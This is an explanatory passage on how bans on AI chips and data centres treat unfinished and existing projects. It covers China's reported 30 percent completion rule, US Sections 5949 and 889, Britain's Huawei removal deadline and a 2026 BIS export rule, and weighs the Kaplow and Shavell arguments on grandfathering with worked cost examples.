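# Exemptions for unfinished and existing projects in bans on AI chips and data centres

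## Why bans on AI hardware spare some unfinished projects

In the autumn of 2025 Chinese regulators ordered state-funded data centres less than 30 percent complete to remove their foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

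An AI data centre is one or more buildings that hold the specialised processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Governments restrict the chips for reasons of national security or industrial policy, and the buildings mostly because of the land, power and water they use. A large site takes years to build, so almost any new restriction affects some unfinished sites. Governments can apply the rule to everyone from the first day or let specified projects continue under the old law. China reportedly based its exemption on the percentage of a project that was complete. Elsewhere, exemptions have depended on whether a project had a building permit or a shipment was already on its way. The fact that qualifies a project for an exemption is the qualifying event, and the date on which officials judge the project's status is the cutoff date. A completion-stage exemption depends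 on how far the project had progressed by then.

### Three kinds of ban

An export ban stops chips from leaving a country or from reaching particular users abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips remotely in a third country. A data centre project under an export ban loses its supply of chips, but construction of the building can continue.

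A government purchasing ban, such as China's order, controls what public money may buy. China's order could apply widely, since Reuters reports that most Chinese data centres have had some state funding. An unfinished data centre remains lawful under such a ban, and the builder can finish it with other chips.

A compute buildout limit caps, pauses or forbids new capacity, regardless of who made the chips. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause in June 2026 but spared developments with valid building permits and complete applications, according to The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that two months later most US states had at least one city or county that had moved towards a pause. Under such a limit, a project that is not exempt loses permission to go ahead, and the builder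 can recover only what the land and equipment sell for.

### Where the money gets stuck

How much a builder loses depends on when the ban arrives. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which about $30 billion goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else. The sites in its database take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power.

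Land is the first expense and the easiest to recover. Epoch AI treats it separately in its cost model because land does not wear out as servers and buildings do. A developer who paid extra for a plot suited to a data centre may still lose that premium. Permits are the next expense. They cost little, but the money spent on fees, surveys and engineering drawings cannot be recovered because the work applies to only one design on one site.

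The grid connection is where a developer starts to spend large sums that are tied to the site. A substation and a high-voltage line have value only where they stand, though another large electricity user might want them. A warehouse company might also take the building's shell, but only at the price of a warehouse.

Power and cooling equipment is the expensive part of the building. Analysts at the broker Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of total spending, with generators and turbines at about 6 percent and transformers at about 5 percent. A developer can resell a transformer that is still in its crate, but once contractors have wired it in, removing it costs money and the developer can't recover what it spent on their labour.

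The largest expense comes next, when the chips arrive. The owner can move the chips and resell them if the law leaves any buyers, but keeping them in storage for a year during a legal dispute is expensive. Epoch AI spreads the cost of each purchase, with interest, over its useful life. It estimates a yearly cost of about 24 cents for every dollar spent on servers and networking, compared with 13 cents for every dollar spent on the facility.

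Installation adds spending on cabling, cooling loops and weeks of testing that the builder cannot recover. After the site is switched on, the builder also has customers and revenue to lose. Big sites open in phases, so a site may be an operating business while part of it is still under construction. Epoch AI forecast in late 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and be fully running only in September 2027.

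Chips are the largest cost of a data centre and also the easiest part to move. On Epoch AI's figures, a finished building without chips accounts for about 32 percent of the total cost, but nearly all the money a builder could not recover.

### Four legal terms

Grandfathering lets projects that existed or were under way before a new rule continue under the old one. For example, if a country bans data centres above 100 megawatts from 1 January, a grandfathered 150-megawatt site that opened the previous summer can keep running indefinitely.

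A savings clause is narrower and lets specified transactions finish if they were already in progress. For example, it might let a buyer take delivery of chips that left port before an export ban began, provided they arrive within a month. The US rule of November 2026 has a conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments en route.

A wind-down period gives companies a fixed time to stop an existing activity or obtain a licence for it. For example, a cloud company that rents restricted chips to a foreign bank might have six months under the old law to end the service or get approval. The same US rule has a similar provision, which gives data centres that already serve Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

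A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the project reached a set stage. If a town bans data centres after a company has obtained its permit and poured the foundations, for example, the company can go to court and win the right to build, even if the council objects. Some legislatures write similar protection into statute. Under the Massachusetts zoning law quoted in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008), a new ordinance does not apply to structures "lawfully begun", or to permits issued, before the first public notice of the hearing on it. Vested rights limit what a drafter may do, whereas a savings clause or wind-down period can be as generous or as strict as the legislature likes.

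### The case for sparing projects

The better argument for sparing a half-built data centre is that finishing it costs society less than building the same one from scratch. Builders first argue that they have already spent money on the project, but this is weak on its own because that money is gone whether or not the project goes ahead.

Builders also argue that they obeyed the existing law and relied on it when planning their projects. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls this argument circular. Builders can reasonably expect relief only if governments usually grant it, so their expectation cannot settle whether governments should. Shavell accepts part of the argument. When people have made durable investments to comply with the old law, forcing them to replace those investments can waste resources, whatever anyone expected.

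A more practical reason to spare unfinished projects is the risk of lawsuits. A developer with a vested right may win in court, and in the United States a government that takes property outright must pay for it. Kaplow notes that compensation is less certain for losses caused by regulation. The risk is therefore most serious for a city that revokes a permit, and probably least serious for a ministry that changes the conditions on future grants.

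Finally, exemptions can weaken opposition to a ban. The people with most to lose from it are few, rich and well organised, and they may stop fighting it if their own projects are safe. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid high prices for their licences and would resist deregulation less if someone compensated them. But the same method helps bad laws pass as well as good ones, and the losers who get relief tend to be those with influence. It also makes lobbying for special treatment more attractive, since the beneficiaries can expect compensation when the treatment ends.

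### The case against

The simplest objection to these exemptions is that they weaken the ban. More than 300 local bans in the United States had delayed only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The delayed capacity was 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected online in 2027. Exemptions may not be the main reason, since a local ban doesn't apply in the next county, but a pause that spares every project with a permit will not stop much in its first year or two.

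Exemptions also favour incumbents, and sometimes leave them better off than if there had been no ban. Kaplow points out that if a government bans a product for new manufacturers only, the existing ones gain protection from competition. Likewise, when nobody else may build data centres, the owner of an exempt site can charge more for its computing power.

A builder who expects a ban also has a reason to hurry. Krieg (2026) reported in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* that two large projects entered Seattle's permitting pipeline just before the city's 2026 moratorium took effect.

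### Kaplow: relief encourages the wrong investments

The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow set out the general theory behind this last objection in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty a business faces. In a later restatement, he compared it with flooding. People who know that a river floods, and who will bear the damage themselves, build less on the flood plain. If the state promises to cover half the damage, they ignore that half and build too much.

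The same reasoning applies to a ban as to a flood. When a firm is deciding whether to invest in a product that may turn out to be dangerous, it should invest less the likelier the danger is, because a ban is likelier too. The firm will take this into account if it expects no relief, but if it expects an exemption, it will ignore the risk of a ban and invest too much. This overinvestment happens years before any official grants relief, and it leaves more of the dangerous product when the ban arrives than there should have been.

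Kaplow also ranks the forms of relief when a product is dangerous. For the same amount of help to the owner, cash compensation does the least harm because production stops. Grandfathering does more harm because it lets existing producers continue. Delaying the rule for everyone is worse still, since new producers can also enter the market before it starts.

The argument against exemptions assumes that the ban is a good one. Kaplow accepts that if a government is about to prohibit something useful, an exemption that weakens the ban does some good. The argument also assumes that firms can bear the risk, which Kaplow expects them to do through insurance and diversified shareholders. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, because one new law hits every policyholder at once, and that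 governments should therefore generally soften such changes. Kaplow is more persuasive than Shavell about a technology giant with millions of shareholders, but his reasoning applies less well to a small developer with everything in one site.

### Shavell: sometimes compliance costs more than it gains

Steven Shavell, also at Harvard, starts with the example of a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A new factory should buy the better and cheaper scrubber now on sale. The old factory would have to pay the full price of the new scrubber, plus the cost of removing the old one, but its pollution would fall only by the difference between the two.

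In Shavell's numerical example, a firm's existing safety device leaves a 7 percent chance of a $700,000 accident, an expected loss of $49,000. A better device would cut the chance to 5 percent and the expected loss to $35,000. It would save $14,000 but costs $20,000, so the law should let the firm keep its existing device. If the accident would instead do $900,000 of damage and a $22,000 device would cut the chance to 4 percent, switching would save $27,000 and the law should require the switch.

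Small changes reverse both answers. If the firm in the first case can sell its old device for $10,000, the net cost of switching falls to $10,000 and the firm should not be exempt. If the firm in the second case faces $8,000 of removal and refitting work, the cost rises to $30,000 and the firm should be exempt.

The scrubber example makes the case for exempting unfinished data centres look stronger than it is, though. The old scrubber already removes some pollution, so a new one adds little. A builder caught by a first-ever cap on computing has usually not had to meet a weaker one before. Shavell also considers a factory with no scrubber and concludes that making it comply brings the full benefit of a new scrubber. In that case, only the extra cost of adapting something already built can justify an exemption.

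Shavell also answers Kaplow. He argues that regulators grant exemptions only where a change would be wasteful, and that firms could not have distorted their earlier precautions in the hope of relief because the old standard already dictated them. This argument works for scrubbers but works badly for a decision that no standard controlled, such as whether to enter the business at all. Shavell concedes that a firm might enter early to win exempt status, and that exemptions should be rarer for that reason. A compute buildout limit concerns exactly this kind of decision, whether to build, so Kaplow's argument mostly holds there.

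### Both arguments on a half-built site

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $44 billion in total. Suppose a developer is building one that will be worth $50 billion when it runs. The developer has spent $10 billion on land, building, power and cooling, and has bought no chips. If work stops today, the land and unused equipment will sell for $3 billion. The government now proposes a buildout limit because running such a site harms other people.

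Finishing costs another $34 billion and yields $50 billion, a gain of $16 billion before counting the harm. Stopping yields $3 billion, so finishing is better if the harm is below $13 billion. An unstarted site would gain only $6 billion, so it is worth building only if the harm is below that. If the harm is between $6 billion and $13 billion, then by Shavell's reasoning the government should forbid new sites and let this one finish. That $7 billion range equals what the developer has spent minus what it could recover, and the percentage built matters only as a rough guide to that amount.

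If the harm is $9 billion, finishing the site leaves a net loss of $3 billion, counting everyone's gains and losses from the first day. Stopping it leaves a net loss of $7 billion, so it is better to finish. But Kaplow's point is that a venture with a $3 billion net loss should never have begun if the developer knew that the ban was coming. A developer sure of an exemption makes its $6 billion profit with or without a ban, so it will start building even when a ban is certain. A developer that expects no exemption will make $6 billion if there is no ban and lose $7 billion if there is one, so it will start only if it puts the chance of a ban below about 46 percent.

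Refusing all exemptions, however, deters too many projects. If the ban comes only when the harm proves real, a site that could finish with or without a ban would be worth starting, for society as a whole, at any chance of a ban below two thirds. When that chance is between 46 and 67 percent, the prospect of a ban without exemptions deters projects that would be worth starting. Charging exempt sites $9 billion for the harm would correct both errors, because this developer would still finish and future developers would start only when the project is worthwhile for society. Shavell argues more generally that people who pay for the harm they cause need no grandfathering. The difficulty is in setting the charge. A city can estimate the cost of strain on its grid, but a defence ministry has no comparable figure for a rival's access to computing power.

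Under a purchasing ban, however, most of the $10 billion is safe, because the building can take other chips, perhaps after some refitting. The developer would lose the difference between the purchase and resale price of any banned chips already on site, and would have to replace them. Under Shavell's test, a site with one finished hall full of foreign chips has a stronger claim to an exemption than a complete campus with empty racks, even though the campus is closer to completion.

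An export ban usually stops chips before they arrive, and the seller can often find another buyer. This helps explain why exemptions for goods in transit may last only a few weeks. The developer abroad may still be left with a $14 billion building and no chips it can lawfully install. The government imposing the ban may not count foreigners' losses, and if the data centres belong to a rival, it may see those losses as the purpose of the ban.

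These calculations need facts that officials rarely have. Shavell expects regulators to rely on averages instead. They would then exempt some firms that could have complied at little cost and force others to comply at great cost. A fixed percentage is one such average. Case-by-case review can draw on better facts, but Kaplow warns that it invites lobbying and leaves investors uncertain. It also raises the question of who should do the reviewing. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, found that scholars had largely neglected this question while debating when relief was justified.

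## China's 30 percent rule and other government purchasing bans

Most public information about China's 30 percent rule comes from two people who described it to Reuters in early November 2025. They said that new data centre projects with any state funding could use only AI chips made in China, and that in the preceding weeks regulators had sent this order to projects that were less than 30 percent complete.

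The ban reportedly covered Nvidia's H20, then the most advanced AI chip the company could legally sell in China, and the more powerful H200 and B200. US export controls barred the sale of those two in China, but buyers could still find them on the grey market.

Some projects stopped before construction began. One source told Reuters about a site in a north-western province where a private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips. Reuters did not name the company or say how many other projects had stopped.

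In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in the north-western provinces of Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centre projects, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for computing services. If construction of most of the others had still not started that autumn, they would have been less than 30 percent complete on almost any definition, though it is unclear how many had state money.

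Regulators had not published the directive when the news broke, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*, and no official text appears to have come out since. Chinese-language coverage does not supply the original wording either. *媒體：中國下令數據中心須採用國產AI晶片* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, relies on Reuters. Its phrase for the threshold, *wangong jindu* (progress towards finishing the works), sounds like a measure of construction, but it is a journalist's rendering of an English article and does not show what the regulators wrote.

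The sources did not say which regulator issued the order and were unsure whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. China's internet regulator and its state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, did not respond to Reuters.

Beijing already wanted fewer data centres when the order came. Malay Mail (2025) reported in July that thousands of centres backed by local governments had produced a glut of computing capacity, and that the state planner was assessing the whole sector. The central government may therefore have seen little loss in cancelling a project that had barely started, even if the developer lost money. The assessment could also have given officials a list of projects and their progress, although no report connects it with the 30 percent rule.

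In August 2025 officials were telling data centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. A developer who did so and ordered the rest from Nvidia could have been in breach of the new instruction within about three months.

### What the order leaves undefined

The reports do not say what the 30 percent measures. Suppose a campus costs 10 billion yuan and its costs divide as in Epoch AI's estimate, with about 3.2 billion for the building, power and cooling and 6.8 billion for computing hardware. When the building is half finished and there are no chips, the project is 50 percent complete by construction work, 16 percent complete by money spent and 0 percent complete by installed computing power. If officials count spending, the developer does not reach 30 percent until the building is about 94 percent paid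 for. (A later section compares these measures in detail.)

Chips are normally installed near the end of construction, so a new building that is less than 30 percent built should have none to remove. The order to remove installed chips makes more sense if officials were measuring spending or installed computing power, or if they had in mind campuses that open one hall at a time.

Those campuses raise the question of what counts as a project. A site might have four planned halls, one running on Nvidia chips and three not yet started. If the whole site counts as one project, it is 25 percent complete, and the owner must remove the Nvidia chips from the working hall. If each hall counts as a separate project, the working hall is finished and goes to case-by-case review, and the order affects only the chips for the other three.

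The date on which progress is measured matters nearly as much, because a project that takes 30 months to build advances by more than 3 percentage points a month on average. Regulators issued their orders over several weeks, and the reports do not say whether they judged progress on the day they issued the directive, the day the developer heard of it or the day someone inspected the site. A site that was 27 percent complete when the directive was issued could easily have passed 30 percent by the time it was inspected.

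It is also unclear who certifies the completion figure. Candidates include the developer, an engineer supervising the works, the local government and the central regulator. A city that has invested in a data centre has a reason to put it just above 30 percent, while an official from Beijing with a quota of projects to cancel might put the same site just below. A later section covers how an outsider could test either figure.

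Whether the order covers a project depends on what counts as state money. Reuters' wording, "any state funds", suggests that even a small grant is enough, and private ownership did not exempt the suspended project in the north-west. But it's unclear whether the order also counts other help a Chinese data centre might get, such as cheap land from a city, discounted electricity, a loan from a state-owned bank or an investment from a provincial fund. A company whose only help is discounted electricity might be outside the ban on one reading and have to remove every foreign chip on another. It's also unclear whether a developer could avoid the ban by repaying a grant.

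The term "domestically made" poses a similar problem. A Chinese company may design a chip and have it manufactured abroad. An order meant to create sales for Chinese designers would allow that chip, but one meant to protect the supply from foreign sanctions would not.

A project more than 30 percent complete got only a review, not an automatic exemption. The reports mention no criteria, timetable or right of appeal. A developer at 35 percent with a large Nvidia order pending had to either wait for a decision or redesign the site around Chinese chips, perhaps unnecessarily. A developer at 29 percent had a worse outcome but could start the redesign at once. Lenders may even have found the project at 35 percent harder to finance.

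### From a ban to an 80 percent target

Policy on foreign chips kept changing in 2026, and none of the later reports mentions the 30 percent threshold. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that in January, Chinese officials told some technology companies that they could buy Nvidia's H200 only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. The officials said companies should buy the chips only when "necessary", but did not define the word. A few days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Beijing would approve purchases for commercial use but keep the chips out of government agencies, state-owned companies, the military and critical infrastructure.

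These exceptions depend on who the buyer is and what the chips are for, so they help a laboratory that has not yet bought anything but not a half-built commercial site. The Decoder suggests that the vagueness was deliberate, because it let officials loosen the limits if Chinese AI models fell behind. That flexibility is useful to a government short of domestic chips, but a builder cannot plan around it, or around case-by-case review of projects above 30 percent.

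In June, Beijing was drafting a much larger plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, as Constantin reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The state planner would lead it, and the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. The plan would connect China's scattered computing facilities into a single grid by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips.

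The 80 percent requirement appears softer than the November 2025 order, which banned all foreign chips from state-funded projects. The two may not be comparable, since the 80 percent covers "core technology" and might apply to the whole network instead of each site. One possible reason for the difference is supply. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, pointed out that Chinese chipmakers might not be able to produce enough chips to meet the 2028 timetable. Another possible reason is that the grid will include existing facilities, some of which already run on Nvidia chips. A 20 percent allowance would let those sites join without replacing their hardware, and officials would not have to decide how complete each one was in 2025. This second explanation is a guess about a draft, and Constantin's account does not mention existing equipment.

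Beijing may also have started to restrict data centre construction. In July 2026 rumours spread that the state planner and the industry ministry had issued guidance limiting the kinds of data centre that local governments may build, according to Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026). If the rumours are right, a local project could comply with the chip rule and still lose permission to go ahead.

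### Projects still designed around Nvidia chips

A year after the order, many Chinese data centre projects still depended on Nvidia. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. They covered projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in total, with designs that called for restricted Nvidia processors such as the H100, H200 and H800. Those involved included local government-backed ventures, universities and regional computing centres, which are the kinds of institution most likely to have state funding.

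This is good evidence that buyers close to the Chinese state still wanted Nvidia chips, but weak evidence that anyone disobeyed the 30 percent rule. The 23 billion yuan includes plans that may never go ahead, and buildings and power systems as well as chips. Some of the facilities were already operating, so they may have been well over 30 percent complete in the autumn of 2025 and been approved on review. Others may have had no state money or been in provinces where the order did not apply. Baptista does not sort the projects by funding or stage of completion. To show a breach, an investigator would need to know a particular site's funding and stage of completion, any decision by the regulators, and whether the site still held foreign chips afterwards.

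One of the projects, a converted commercial site in the north-western province of Gansu, was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year. Baptista could not establish whether the chips arrived. The 30 percent rule would be hard to apply to the site because a converted building already has walls and a roof when the project starts, so it might count as more than 30 percent built before the developer has spent anything on computing.

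A developer that thought it was breaking an order from Beijing would probably not advertise the fact in a procurement notice. These developers more likely thought the order did not cover them, or expected officials to make an exception.

Figures for the whole market do not settle the matter. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia had 34 percent of Chinese AI-accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026, although Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, had said the previous year that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. Baptista notes that the two figures measure different things, since Nvidia's statements concern what the company can sell directly. A market-wide share also includes sales to private companies with no state funding, which the order did not restrict.

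Individual purchases by public institutions are more relevant. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is under US sanctions, was still getting Nvidia products in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The Washington research group C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025, before the order, to mid-January 2026, after it. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reported that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for about $1.7 million, enough to fill seven ordinary eight-chip servers. These buyers almost certainly have state money, but an established supercomputing centre is not obviously a "new data centre project", and officials reportedly agreed in January to exempt university laboratories.

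C4ADS also found that buyers often included restricted processors in large orders covering many products and vendors. It worried that US regulators would miss the processors. A Chinese official using procurement records to enforce the 30 percent rule would have the same difficulty.

### Section 5949 leaves installed chips alone

A US purchasing ban treats installed equipment in almost the opposite way. Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 stops federal agencies from buying products or services that contain certain Chinese semiconductors. It names three companies: the contract chipmaker SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC (the law firm Venable, 2023). The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027, five years after the act became law.

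The exemption is in a "rule of construction", a clause on how not to interpret the ban, and has two main parts. First, nobody has to remove or replace covered chips that are "resident in equipment, systems, or services" before the effective date, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Second, owners may keep using that equipment "throughout the lifecycle of such existing equipment", in the words quoted by *The NDAA Includes Prohibitions Targeting Semiconductors Similar to Section 889*. The cutoff date is therefore the date the ban begins. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, told its readers that they could keep installing products with the chips until then and use them for the rest of the products' working lives.

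This exemption applies to the equipment, however complete the surrounding project is. Suppose a federal laboratory is building a data centre in December 2027 and has installed 200 of 1,000 planned servers, all with CXMT memory. The 200 may stay, but the laboratory must find other memory for the remaining 800. Someone needs a reliable inventory of what was on site on the last day before the ban, but no official has to decide how complete the project is.

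The exemption covers chips "resident" in equipment, which is narrower than covering all chips already bought. Memory installed in a server seems to qualify, even if the server is still in its crate, but spare memory modules on a shelf probably do not. The exemption also has no fixed end date. A laboratory can keep using a server as long as it keeps repairing it, although buying a new CXMT module to replace a failed one would be a new purchase under the ban.

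Small changes in wording could change what the exemption protects. US agencies restated it in an early notice, Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024), writing that agencies need not remove products "resident in equipment, systems, or services, prior to the effective date". Because of the last comma, a reader could think that the exemption ends on that date and removal becomes compulsory in December 2027. The second half of the exemption rules out this reading by allowing use throughout the equipment's lifecycle, so a drafter who copied only the first half would lose that protection.

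The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the purchasing rules for US agencies, proposed a rule in February 2026 to implement part of Section 5949. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), kept the 2027 date and was open for comment until 20 April. It would require bidders for federal contracts to make a certification about covered chips, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China*, so the government would rely partly on what sellers declare.

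The ban also applies when an agency extends or renews a contract, as MeriTalk's *FAR Council Proposes Ban on Adversary-Linked Chips in Federal Contracts* reported. This limits the exemption for agencies that rent computing power. An agency that owns a server with YMTC storage can run it until it fails, but one that pays for a cloud service that uses the same storage may have to change supplier when the contract is due for renewal.

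Section 5949 also lets an agency head waive the ban for up to two years at a time, and renew the waiver, if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the exception would not compromise critical national security interests. Waivers cover new purchases, while installed equipment is exempt without an application.

### Section 889 pushes contractors to remove equipment

Congress was stricter in Section 889 of the defence act for 2019, which covers telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE and surveillance equipment from several other Chinese companies. Part A, in force since August 2019, stops agencies from buying systems in which such equipment is a substantial or essential component. Part B took effect a year later and stops agencies from signing, extending or renewing contracts with any company that uses the equipment in this way, even in work unrelated to the government.

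Part B does not order companies to remove equipment, but a company with Huawei switches in its offices cannot keep both the switches and its federal contracts. A defence contractor therefore has little choice but to remove them. The rule applies only to the company that signs the contract, not to its affiliates or subcontractors, according to JD Supra's *FY 2023 NDAA Muddies the Water*. Part B also exempts equipment that cannot route or inspect the data passing through it, since such equipment poses less risk of spying.

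The waiver in Section 889 works more like a wind-down period. An agency head could give a company a single waiver, which had to end within two years of the relevant part taking effect. To get it, the company had to justify the delay, disclose all the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for phasing it out. The last of these waivers expired in August 2022. The director of national intelligence can still grant others on security grounds.

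Section 889 is also clearer than China's reported order about how state funding triggers the ban. Recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend that money on the banned equipment, but a hospital with a small federal grant can still buy a Huawei router with its own funds. The Chinese order leaves open how much state money brings a project under the ban, so a small grant could restrict every chip in a data centre.

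According to Venable, the original amendment that became Section 5949 would have treated Chinese chips like Huawei equipment by adding them to Section 889, including its ban on companies that use them. Trade groups objected that contractors would have to trace their supply chains down to individual components. The objection has some force, because a Chinese memory chip may be inside a printer, a lift or a payroll supplier's server, where it is harder to find than a labelled Huawei antenna. The final version drops the penalty for a contractor's own use of the chips and confines part of its ban to critical systems. JD Supra suggests that pressure from industry may explain why this version is milder. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) counted the protection for installed equipment among the provisions that make Section 5949 less burdensome than Section 889.

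### Britain set a removal date seven years ahead

In January 2020 the British government kept Huawei out of the sensitive core of 5G mobile networks and capped its share of the outer parts at 35 percent. A few months later, US sanctions cut Huawei off from US chip technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the equipment it would make without that technology. The government then stopped new purchases of Huawei equipment and ordered the removal of equipment already installed.

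Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament in July 2020 that operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after 31 December that year and had to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. He expected the restrictions announced that year to cost up to £2 billion and delay the spread of 5G by two to three years. The 2027 removal deadline did not apply to older mobile networks.

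Under the first version of the Huawei ban, an operator could have stockpiled equipment before the ban on purchases began and gone on installing it for years. In November 2020 the government closed this gap by forbidding new installations after September 2021. China's reported order avoids the problem because it controls which chips a project uses, regardless of when the project bought them. Under Section 5949, stockpiling is less useful to an agency that has to install equipment before the cutoff date to be sure of keeping it.

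The government made the timetable legally binding in October 2022. After operators asked for more time, it gave them until December 2023, instead of January 2023, to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, but it kept the final deadline of 2027. There is no general waiver, so an operator in difficulty has to persuade the minister to change the order.

### Removing equipment or leaving it in place

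| Rule | New purchases | Installed items | Deadline | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 30 percent rule, as reported | State-funded projects may use only Chinese-made AI chips | Projects under 30 percent complete must remove foreign chips; regulators decide on the rest | None reported; orders went out in autumn 2025 | None reported beyond case-by-case review |
| Section 5949 (US) | Agencies may not buy products or services containing covered Chinese chips | May stay in use for the life of the equipment | 23 December 2027 | Up to two years, renewable, if no compliant product is available; others for national security |
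| Section 889 (US) | Agencies may not buy covered equipment or contract with companies that use it | No direct order to remove, but contractors that keep it lose federal work | August 2019 for agency purchases; August 2020 for contractors' use | One waiver per company, now expired; others from the intelligence director |
| Britain's Huawei order | No Huawei 5G equipment after 2020; no installation after September 2021 | Operators must remove it from 5G networks | End of 2027 | None in general; the minister can change the order |

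These rules would treat the same site differently. Suppose a company with a government grant and government customers has finished one hall of a planned five, with 1,000 foreign chips running in it. Under the Chinese rule, if officials treat the site as one project that is 20 percent complete, the company must remove the 1,000 chips and equip all five halls with domestic ones. A rule like Section 5949 would let it run the 1,000 chips until they wore out, but its government customers could not buy services that relied on new foreign chips. A rule like Section 889 would let it keep the chips only if it gave up those customers. A rule like Britain's would let it use the chips for several more years and then require their removal.

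Whether a ban should exempt installed equipment depends mainly on the government's aim. If the government fears that a foreign supplier might spy through its equipment or switch it off, the danger lasts as long as the equipment is running, so exempting installed items leaves much of it in place. This is the best argument for Britain's policy and for the contractor ban in Section 889. If the aim is to build up domestic suppliers, a ban on new purchases achieves most of that, because removing an installed chip does not take back the money the foreign seller received for it.

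China seems to have had both aims. Removing foreign chips from early-stage projects creates extra orders for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and it reduces the foreign hardware in state-funded sites. But the order may let the most advanced projects keep their foreign chips, even though they are likely to have the most. That would be strange if spying were the main worry. The order looks more like an attempt to win sales for Chinese companies without wrecking projects in which local governments had already invested heavily.

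Private data centres in China without state money could still use the removed chips, so a developer might recover much of the purchase price by selling them on the grey market. That would weaken the case for an exemption, as in Shavell's example of the resold safety device. The developer would still have to pay to remove the chips and adapt the site to Chinese ones, and many engineers prefer Nvidia's software.

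A long removal deadline has less effect on AI chips than on mobile networks, because cloud companies commonly write off their AI servers over five or six years. If a government gave them seven years to remove foreign chips, as Britain gave its mobile operators, most would have replaced the chips by then anyway, so the deadline would be close to the lifetime exemption in Section 5949. A government that wants the chips removed before their owners would replace them anyway has to set a date within two or three years and accept that owners will lose part of the chips' value.

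The less notice a ban gives, the more it needs a completion threshold. Congress gave buyers five years' warning of Section 5949, long enough for an agency to finish most projects under way in 2022 or redesign them around other chips. The Chinese order reportedly applied within weeks to projects that developers had planned under looser rules. Regulators therefore had to choose which unfinished sites to exempt, and they reportedly did so using a percentage they had not publicly defined.

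## Shipments, contracts and running services in US export controls

When US officials tighten an export control, they usually exempt individual transactions based on how far each has progressed, regardless of how much of the data centre is finished. Chips already on a ship may therefore reach a company that has not started building, while a company with a nearly complete building may lose the chips it ordered.

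This approach suits export law, which concerns goods that cross a border. A shipment leaves records with a carrier and with customs officers, who have little reason to help the buyer qualify, but US officials cannot easily inspect a building in another country. BIS has sometimes protected whole sites, such as Korean companies' chip factories in China, but it gave those permissions to named companies and did not base them on a percentage.

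The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Federal Register document 2026-23529) on 19 November 2026. The rule has a short exemption for shipments and weaker relief for services already running. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public can comment afterwards. Because of an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI.

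### Two licence requirements

The licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It applies if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The rule goes by the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is a Chinese customer even if all its staff are in Singapore.

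The control applies to shipments from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. US export rules often exclude foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster says this exclusion does not apply here. A server that a Taiwanese company builds around Nvidia chips is therefore subject to the same control as the chips.

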